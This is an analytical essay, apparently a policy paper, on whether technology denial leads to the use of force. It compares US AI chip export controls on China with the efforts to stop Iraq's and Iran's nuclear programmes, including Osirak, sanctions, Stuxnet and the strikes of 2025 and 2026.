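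An 80 percent share of a market in which the best foreign products are banned does not show independence. Huawei would have that share whether it sold 80 chips to Nvidia's 20 or 80,000 to Nvidia's 20,000. Output is a more useful measure. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in giving a low number, since it made the controls look effective, and production has probably grown since.

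Shortages of advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory hold back China's production of AI chips. ASML can't sell China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, so SMIC prints fine patterns with older equipment by exposing the same layer of silicon several times, which is slow and spoils more chips. Chinese firms are only starting to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Huawei can compensate for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but this uses more electricity, and every extra chip needs memory too. The December 2024 rule restricting exports of this memory to China was therefore well aimed.

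### A large compute gap and a small model gap

One 2026 estimate puts China's share of the world's AI compute near 14 percent, which suggests the controls are working, but the performance of recent models suggests they are not. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute found two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

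Both figures in the second pair are imperfect measures of the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch's estimate compares open models with the best models overall, and it serves as a measure of Chinese models only because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open ones. The Security Institute tested one kind of skill in two models. Both comparisons also leave out models that American and Chinese companies have not yet released. Still, they agree well enough to rule out a gap of several years in the abilities they cover.

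The two gaps can coexist because a country doesn't need most of the world's chips to train a good model. Suppose the world had 10 million chips like the H100 and China had 14 percent, or 1.4 million. A training run of 10^26 calculations, ten times the size of the earlier example, would need about 32,500 of them for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, or a little over 2 percent of China's supply. A few leading companies could each carry out such a run if enough of the chips were in one place.

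Followers have other advantages that chip controls do not remove. They can read what the leaders publish, skip experiments that failed elsewhere and train their models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation. Waiting for better methods helps them less. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two thirds a year, a developer four months behind would save only about 30 percent.

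China's shortage would then appear in areas that model tests don't measure. A company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas before a big training run, serve fewer customers and run fewer copies of a model at once. For military or economic power, the number of copies may matter more than the quality of the best model. An army that can run ten million copies of a slightly worse model could be better off than one that can run one million copies of a slightly better one. If power depends mainly on quantity, the controls have probably slowed the shift in power quite a lot, but if it depends on having the best model first, they have achieved very little, because the lead is only four months.

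Estimating the effect of the controls from either gap requires knowing what would have happened without them. China might still have had 14 percent of world compute, because American cloud companies spend far more than Chinese ones, or it might have had 30 percent. Its models might have been level with American ones, or they might have been worse than they are, because scarcity wouldn't have forced Chinese engineers to economise.

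Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't help much either. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rule came out, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. The controls were also leaky for most of the period. Chinese companies had the A800 for a year, then the H20, then the H200, and they could rent better chips abroad throughout. The small gap between American and Chinese models is therefore decent evidence that partial denial doesn't keep a capable rival far behind. It is weaker evidence about the effects of strict denial, which Washington has yet to try for any length of time.

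The deadline of 17 February 2027 may provide a better test. If Chinese developers have depended on rented compute, their lag should grow in the generation of models after the deadline. But Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in the same season, so it will be hard to tell which of the two caused any increase.

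## Iraq: supplier pressure, sabotage, air strikes and invasion

Chip controls have been in place for only four years, too short a time to show whether efforts to deny a country a technology end in the use of force. The record for Iraq's nuclear programme is complete. Between 1975 and 2003, other governments tried to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, using methods that ranged from quiet requests to its suppliers to a full invasion.

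### From the French contract to the air strike

A country can get the material for a nuclear bomb by enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 percent to around 90 percent, or by irradiating uranium in a reactor to make plutonium. Around the end of 1974 Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005). France refused, and in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq Osirak, a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

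Israel wanted France to cancel the sale. It tried diplomacy first, then leaked alarming stories about the reactor to embarrass the French government, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. The United States put pressure on Italy, which was supplying shielded rooms where technicians could extract plutonium from used fuel. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* recounts that in July 1979 American diplomats told the Italians of their "strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability. Neither supplier pulled out. Both bought a lot of Iraqi oil, and France thought its safeguards were good enough. France did try to replace the reactor's weapons-grade fuel with a new fuel called Caramel, which is useless for a bomb, but Iraq objected and Caramel wasn't yet on the market. In 1980 France sent about 12 kilograms of the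 original fuel.

Israeli agents had meanwhile turned to sabotage. On 6 April 1979 they set off explosions in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on France's Mediterranean coast, where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Iraq couldn't make such a core itself, and the Arms Control Association estimates that destroying it would have delayed the reactor by years. The explosions only damaged the core, and two years later Osirak was within months of starting up, so the sabotage can't have delayed it much. But the attack led France to insist that French staff supervise the reactor on site for ten years, which made the reactor harder to misuse.

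The next targets were people working on the Iraqi programme. On 14 June 1980 an assassin killed Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian engineer with a leading role in it, in a Paris hotel room. Two Iraqi engineers also died on trips to Europe. Most accounts blame Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Saddam gave his senior scientists cash and cars to keep them working. The French fuel arrived the month after el-Meshad's death. The Arms Control Association finds that the killings had no material effect.

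By October 1980 the head of Mossad had reportedly told Prime Minister Menachem Begin that only an air strike could stop the programme. Iran, newly at war with Iraq, had bombed the site on 30 September but avoided the reactor. When Begin's security cabinet met on 14 October, the head of military intelligence thought Iraq needed five to ten years to produce material for a bomb. Begin relied on a worst-case estimate of one to two years. Israel also expected the reactor to start running in mid-1981, after which bombing it might spread radioactive material, so Begin faced a deadline regardless of how close Iraq was to a weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

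### What Osirak could have produced

Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about five kilograms of plutonium. The estimates Reiter collects of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ by a factor of eight.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
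| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still and thought a single warhead's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

All these figures assume that nobody would have noticed Iraq making plutonium. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly, and French technicians at the reactor filed daily reports. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used far more fuel than research required. France could have refused to send more, whereas a seller of AI chips loses that leverage once it delivers them.

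Critics doubted that inspection would have worked. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid and could have done so again. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also began a crash programme to turn the 12 kilograms of weapons-grade fuel it had into a bomb, but the programme failed. Inspection seems to deter a government only while it fears getting caught. If Osirak had operated as planned, Iraq might have had up to 24 kilograms of such fuel to divert. That may be a better argument for the strike than the plutonium, although France decided by December 1981 to supply only Caramel in future. Reiter finds no solid evidence that the strike prompted this decision, and a month before the raid France had elected a president who favoured tighter nuclear controls.

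American documents released in 2021 also strongly suggest that the European suppliers had already contained Iraq's ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021).

### How the strike changed the programme

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack on Osirak triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how for a later, uninspected reactor. Saddam wanted a bomb, but his government had done little to organise the work. It had even arrested a senior scientist, and then arrested another, Jafar Dhia Jafar, for complaining about the first arrest.

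After the raid, Saddam freed Jafar and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as cover, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Those figures are rough. They come from Jafar's memoir and from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. Several people who knew Hamza's work accuse him of exaggerating, and it isn't clear what period the $10 billion covers. Iraq's war with Iran might have led to some of the growth anyway. Still, Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the effort became much more determined.

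The programme also took a different technical route. The Duelfer Report, the American government's 2004 account of Iraq's weapons programmes, found that losing Osirak "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005). By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes, and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq could have had enough for two by 1995.

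Israel had known who was supplying the Osirak reactor and roughly what they had sold. Destroying it helped push Iraq towards suppliers that were much harder to monitor. In the 1980s Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and a specialised camera from Japan, and had a Yugoslav-built plant for another method of uranium enrichment.

Defenders of the strike argue that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by a decade or more. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. The most careful defence that Reiter discusses is Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 argument that losing Osirak forced Iraq onto a harder route, and that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 proves the strike worked. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that this route, enrichment, was harder and slower. But Reiter objects that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times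 Israel's own estimate. Iraqi scientists also hadn't solved the problems of weapon design, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even with enough plutonium.

The strike could have delayed an Iraqi bomb by a full decade only if Iraq had been on course to build one by about the mid-1980s, which is very unlikely given the reactor, the French staff and the state of the programme. It may have caused a shorter delay or none at all. Nobody knows how long the programme would have remained half-hearted without the strike.

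Other countries might react differently from Iraq, which had the scientists and the money to try another way. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the brief that a country with very little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to start again. The Arms Control Association thinks Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor shows that force can end a programme if the country can't rebuild.

### War, inspections and sanctions

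Iraq's invasion of Kuwait interrupted the programme. The American-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to reverse that invasion, so the war is poor evidence that denial leads to force, even though coalition aircraft bombed nuclear sites. The bombing missed significant parts of the enrichment programme because planners didn't know about them. UN inspectors found and destroyed the rest after the war. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, in The American Conservative, describes the inspectors' surprise at the programme's extent. Iraq had built it during a decade of regular IAEA inspections at its declared sites.

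In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes under inspection. It kept the trade embargo it had imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and tied lifting the ban on Iraqi exports to disarmament. On paper, Iraq could end much of the embargo by complying, an option China doesn't have under the chip controls. But American policy gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, because it suggested that sanctions might continue even if Iraq disarmed. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official policy.

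The denial still worked, though it badly hurt ordinary Iraqis. By the late 1990s the IAEA found no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material. The embargo limited what the government could import and how it could spend its oil revenue. But the inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

### The invasion of 2003

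In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Much of the argument was about a shipment of aluminium tubes bound for Iraq and intercepted in Jordan in 2001. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The interception was a success for the embargo, but American officials cited the tubes as evidence that Iraq was getting closer to a bomb.

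Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March. The Duelfer Report later concluded that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since. Sanctions and inspections had taken away his means of building a bomb. But the report also found that he hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions were gone, so it was reasonable to worry about what would happen if they collapsed.

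Iraq's behaviour made the success hard to believe. It had obstructed inspectors for years and secretly destroyed some of its weapons and equipment in 1991, so it couldn't later prove they were gone. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons. After the surprise of 1991, American officials had good reason to distrust a report that inspectors had found nothing.

Such a report should change an official's mind more if the inspectors were likely to find a hidden programme. Suppose officials think there is a 60 percent chance that a programme exists, and inspectors would find it half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls only to 43 percent. In the earlier numerical example, no offer could keep the peace once the chance passed about 22 percent. Inspectors who would find a programme nine times out of ten could lower the chance from 60 to 13 percent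 with one clean report. Inspectors who would find it only half the time would need three clean reports, each based on a fresh search, to lower it to 16 percent, and the inspectors in Iraq had less than four months.

The invasion had other causes besides disbelief. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the Bush administration less willing to accept risks, and some of its members had wanted Saddam gone for years. The administration also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons. Under Coe's theory of costly peace, the United States could have chosen to invade without being mistaken about the weapons, if it believed that containment had become more expensive than war. But the public case for war relied on the claim that containment was failing, and it would have been much harder to make if people had known that Iraq had no active weapons programme.

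### Which claim fits the case

Israel attacked Iraq in 1981, when French controls were probably holding, and the United States invaded in 2003, after sanctions and inspections had worked for over a decade. Both cases count against the replacement claim, which implies that no attack is needed while denial works. The claim is right that denial can stop a programme, since Iraq got no closer to a bomb between 1991 and 2003. But that success also depended on force, because the Security Council had imposed the terms on a defeated country, and American and British aircraft patrolled over Iraq throughout.

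The prelude claim fits the order of events better. Israel went from diplomacy to sabotage and killings, and then to bombing, as each measure failed to stop the reactor. But the claim is also that force follows when denial stops working. Denial was failing most badly in the late 1980s, when Iraq was secretly buying enrichment technology, yet no government attacked Iraq over this because outsiders didn't know how far the programme had got. In Iraq, the use of force depended much more on what leaders believed about the programme than on its actual progress.

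The replacement claim therefore also requires that the denying government can tell when denial is working and will believe it. The chip controls do little to ensure this. They don't put inspectors in Chinese data centres, and Washington has only rough estimates of how many chips Chinese companies have smuggled or rented. Because China has nuclear weapons, acting on a mistaken estimate would be far more dangerous than it was in Iraq, so American leaders have a strong reason to demand better evidence before they use force.

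## Iran: supplier controls, sabotage and the strikes of 2025 and after

Iran decided in 1985, during its war with Iraq, to work on enriching uranium, and it hid the work for years. Its government has always said that the programme is peaceful. Other governments tried for some thirty years to keep Iran from getting the means to build a bomb before Israel and the United States openly attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. In one respect Iran is a better test of technology denial than Iraq after 1991, because the countries denying it technology had not recently defeated it in a war.

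### Pressure on suppliers, and the Khan network

In the 1990s the United States mainly put pressure on Iran's suppliers. In 1995 Russia signed a contract worth about $800 million to finish a power reactor at Bushehr, which a German company had abandoned after the revolution of 1979. Russian officials had also agreed to discuss selling Iran a centrifuge plant. President Clinton objected to both, and Boris Yeltsin dropped the centrifuge plant but went ahead with the reactor. This concession removed the greater risk, because a centrifuge plant can make bomb material directly, while Russia later agreed to supply Bushehr's fuel and take it back after use.

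China wanted American companies to be free to sell it reactors, so in 1997 it promised Washington not to start any new nuclear projects with Iran. It also cancelled a plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges spin. But Iran already had the designs and built the plant itself at Isfahan.

Until 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, mostly controlled items made specially for nuclear use. That year, after inspectors learned how Iraq had equipped its secret nuclear programme, the group added dual-use equipment and materials to its lists.

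These rules did little to stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used them for Pakistan's bomb and then sold them. Iran bought drawings and sample parts from his network in 1987, then more drawings and parts for about 500 machines in the mid-1990s. Khan did not need a licence for drawings he already had, and his associates could order parts from workshops in countries with weak controls.

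Iran had its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not enrich uranium on any scale until about 2007. Supplier controls explain some of that delay, because Khan's design was old and unreliable and Iran could not simply buy a better one. But Iran also froze enrichment for about two years from late 2003 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, after an exile group revealed its plant at Natanz. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, although Israel contends that it secretly continued parts of that work.

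The talks failed, Iran resumed enrichment, and in December 2006 the UN Security Council banned states from supplying it with most nuclear technology. By then Iran could make its own centrifuges, though it still had to buy some of the materials abroad.

### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Advocates of sabotaging AI projects also cite it. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, apparently because of the damage.

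Estimates differ on how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. American officials told the New York Times that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the effect was small and that Iran may even have gained from the attack by learning where its plant was vulnerable. Production figures support her view that the effect was small. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas grew from about 1,800 to about 3,200 kilograms in the year to November 2010, when the damage should have shown most clearly.

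The stock would probably have grown faster without Stuxnet, since Iran had a limited supply of the special materials that centrifuges need. Each broken machine was therefore harder to replace than it would have been for a country that could buy freely, so denial and sabotage reinforced each other. Stuxnet may also have helped persuade Israeli leaders not to bomb Iran, which they seriously considered between 2010 and 2012. If so, part of the effect that the replacement claim attributes to denial came from a covert attack.

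Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment. A fifth man, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived an attack and later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation. The killings had no obvious effect on Iran's enrichment figures. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in February 2010, then moved that work to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. By late 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, and the US government thought Iran could make enough material for a bomb in two to three months.

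### The agreement of 2015

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions, in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised:

- to enrich no further than 3.67 percent for 15 years
- to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, also for 15 years
- to enrich with about 5,000 of its oldest type of centrifuge for ten years, and not to enrich at Fordow for 15
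- to let the IAEA watch its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium supply for 25

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and put some 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal. It could again buy nuclear equipment abroad, through a channel that the other parties monitored. The governments that had withheld nuclear technology for twenty years allowed some sales in exchange for being able to track where the technology went.

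The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. The permitted stock held about 7.5 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iran could not have made a bomb from it even with perfect equipment. It would have had to start again from natural uranium while inspectors watched, which American officials estimated would take a year or more.

Denial helped the talks succeed. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half, so relief from them was a valuable offer. But Iran had lived with sanctions for years without giving way, and the talks succeeded only after Washington accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment, which denial had aimed to prevent entirely.

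Critics, above all the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, objected that the limits would expire. President Obama conceded that, towards the end of the 15 years, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb could shrink almost to zero. This is the problem of foreseeable lapse described in the bargaining model. The agreement reduced this problem by lifting the limits in stages, but a government that expected Iran to be just as hostile in 2031 still had a reason to attack before then.

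President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. He objected to the expiry dates and to the absence of any limits on Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and he expected pressure to produce a better agreement. Bargaining models mostly focus on the risk that a rising state will break its promises, but in this case the stronger state did so first.

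### From 3.67 to 60 percent

Iran stayed within the limits for another year, hoping European governments would offset the American sanctions, and then began to exceed the limits. Sabotage also resumed. Most accounts blame Israel for the attacks in the table.

| Event | What Iran did afterwards |
|---|---|
| The United States leaves the agreement, May 2018 | Exceeds the limits on its stock and enrichment level from July 2019 |
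| An explosion wrecks a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, July 2020 | Begins a replacement inside a nearby mountain |
| Gunmen kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old warhead effort, November 2020 | Enriches to 20 percent from January 2021 and cuts back inspections in February |
| An explosion cuts the power at Natanz and damages thousands of centrifuges, April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent within a week |

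Iran might have taken some of these steps anyway, to gain leverage in talks with the new Biden administration. But within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed the law requiring 20 percent enrichment and fewer inspections, and Iranian officials presented the move to 60 percent as a response to the blackout. Each attack destroyed equipment that Iran could replace, and Iran then took a step that was harder to undo.

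Uranium enriched to 60 percent is closer to weapons grade than it may seem, because a plant has already done about 99 percent of the work of making weapons-grade material. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the unwanted isotope, uranium-238, for every atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 26 at 3.67 percent enrichment, four at 20 percent, and less than one at 60 percent.

By September 2021, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Iran's programme was advancing rapidly while the IAEA was losing its ability to notice if Iran moved equipment to secret sites. JNS's *Iran a month away from creating nuclear bomb* reported a worst-case estimate of 30 days from their institute. Despite the headline, the estimate covered only the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb. Iran would still have had to turn that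 material into a working weapon.

The table below compares the position at the end of each phase. The third column includes only uranium held as gas, the form centrifuges can use.

| Date | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | Estimated time to one bomb's worth of material |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013, after denial and sabotage | 20% | About 5,000 kg | Two to three months |
| 2016 to mid-2019, under the agreement | 3.67% | At most 203 kg | A year or more |
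| June 2025, after the agreement's collapse | 60% | About 9,040 kg | Less than a week |
| November 2026, after two rounds of strikes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Talks on reviving the agreement failed in 2022. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by 13 June 2025. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs.

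### The strikes of June 2025

In the spring of 2025 Iran and the United States were negotiating again. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and that day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel attacked Iran that day.

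Over twelve days the Israeli air force hit Natanz, Isfahan and an unfinished reactor at Khondab, as well as air defences, missile sites, generals and at least a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel needed American help at Fordow because it had no conventional bomb that could reach the halls under the mountain. The IAEA assesses that the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, and it confirms that another 13 facilities were not damaged.

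Trump immediately said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, while other American officials soon put the delay at about two years. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and later serious.

Some of this disagreement was political, but people were also measuring success differently. Those who counted centrifuges had reason to consider the strikes a great success. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported the Institute for Science and International Security's finding that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 machines and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. But most of the 60 percent enriched uranium probably survived, and a country that has it needs only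 a small fraction of that many centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade.

The later American estimates took both into account. Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could make the material and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they put it at nine months to a year, according to Ynetnews' sources. The strikes therefore added three to nine months. These figures measure how long Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb, not whether it would decide to. They may be too low. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the institute, told the outlet that the killings had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work, and argued that "know-how certainly can be destroyed".

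### The uranium and the inspectors

The strikes also left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's nuclear work. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They stopped work when the attacks began, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. After the Osirak strike, Iraq at least kept letting inspectors into its declared sites.

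The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed new procedures with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo in September 2025. But Britain, France and Germany had already started the process that brought back UN sanctions later that month, and Iran never carried out the procedures. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking it to account for its uranium.

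Iranian officials said that the damage to Natanz and Fordow had stopped enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had probably survived. The IAEA believes that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

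Iran had told the agency on 2 February 2026 that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later the agency asked to check the tunnels, and Iran repeated that position. The argument is obviously convenient for Iran, but it also makes some sense. Israel attacked the day after the board's finding in 2025, and a government that expects more bombing has little reason to report where its uranium is.

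### The war of 2026

Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. On 27 February the IAEA reported to its members again. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western governments believed most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was intact. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger war, whose opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

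Vice President JD Vance said the goal was to keep Iran from ever obtaining a nuclear weapon. Trump also called on Iranians to overthrow their government, and most American attacks targeted conventional forces, leaders and arms factories rather than nuclear sites. According to the IAEA, attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr, and severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab.

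Two months into the war, US agencies still estimated that Iran needed up to a year to build a bomb, Ynetnews reported. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence work on the programme, explained that Iran seemed to have all of its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops to take the uranium from the Isfahan tunnels. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the best case that the war had some nuclear benefit, arguing that Iran could no longer defend its sites if it rushed to build a bomb. That is a real gain, but the attackers can use it only if they find the right site in time.

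Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The Pentagon estimated in November that the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion in military spending. Iran and the United States agreed a truce in April and signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. American analysts concluded that month that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

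Inspectors visited Bushehr at the start of June. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) complained that they did not get into any Iranian nuclear facility over the summer. In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Both have a veto on the Security Council, so the referral is unlikely to lead to much.

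On 13 November the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the new plant at Isfahan. Reuters reported that, seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, the agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

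Some evidence suggests that the strikes have at least kept the known plants shut. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But in late November Albright's institute reported unusually fast construction at a new site inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thinks the site could be for missiles or other weapons but that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. Earthworks there began in December 2025, six months after the first strikes.

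Neither side had moved much by the end of November. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the uranium would stay in the country, and the head of Iran's security council said the same, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile* reports that Araghchi, asked about calls to change Iran's nuclear doctrine, said it had not changed "for now". Trump was inclined to resume strikes in the new year if there was no agreement, according to JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026). Rai (2026), in *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, quotes him saying that the United States would "absolutely hit" Pickaxe Mountain, the site that Iran began building after the explosion of 2020, though he added that he had seen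 no real activity there.

### Why force came when it did

On a first reading, Iran fits the prelude claim very well. Suppliers' refusal to sell pushed Iran towards Khan's network and then towards making its own centrifuges, which left suppliers with less to withhold. American presidents of both parties had declared an Iranian bomb intolerable, and when pressure and sabotage did not stop the programme, Israel and the United States bombed it.

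The dates fit less well. If force follows when denial fails, an attack might have come around 2007, when Iran first enriched uranium on a large scale, in 2013, when it was two to three months from a bomb's worth of material, or in 2021 or 2022, when that time fell to weeks. The war of February 2026 is even harder to explain this way. Bas and Coe's model predicts an attack when success looks imminent, but US agencies thought at the time that Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb, about twice as far as before the first strikes, and Iran had no enrichment plant known to be working. The model's supporters could reply that suspicion had grown because nobody could inspect the uranium any more, even though the estimated time to a bomb had lengthened.

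Iran's weakness explains the timing much better. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed much of the group's arsenal. An Israeli raid in October damaged Iran's air defences, and Syria's government, which was friendly to Iran, fell in December. Attacking Iran had looked very dangerous for twenty years. It was now much less dangerous, but Iran would probably rebuild. By February 2026 Iran was weaker still, with a collapsing currency and mass protests.

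The bargaining model shows how strong this motive can be. In the earlier example, a state with a steady 70 percent chance of winning accepts peace in return for 60 percent of the prize. Suppose a bad year for its rival raises that chance to 75 percent, and everyone expects it to fall back to 70. The state then needs 110 percent of the prize to stay at peace, which nobody can offer. The model overstates the motive because it assumes that the winner keeps the prize permanently, and neither round of strikes on Iran settled anything permanently. But a brief advantage can be a reason for war even when the rival's programme has not advanced.

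There was so much to bomb because the agreement had broken down. Its limits on enrichment and stocks still had more than five years to run in June 2025. If all sides had kept to them, Iran would not have had enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and an attack would have been far harder to justify. Israel might have attacked anyway, since its government never accepted the agreement and objected to much else about Iran. The United States seems less likely to have joined in, and Israel probably could not have done serious damage to Fordow without American bombs.

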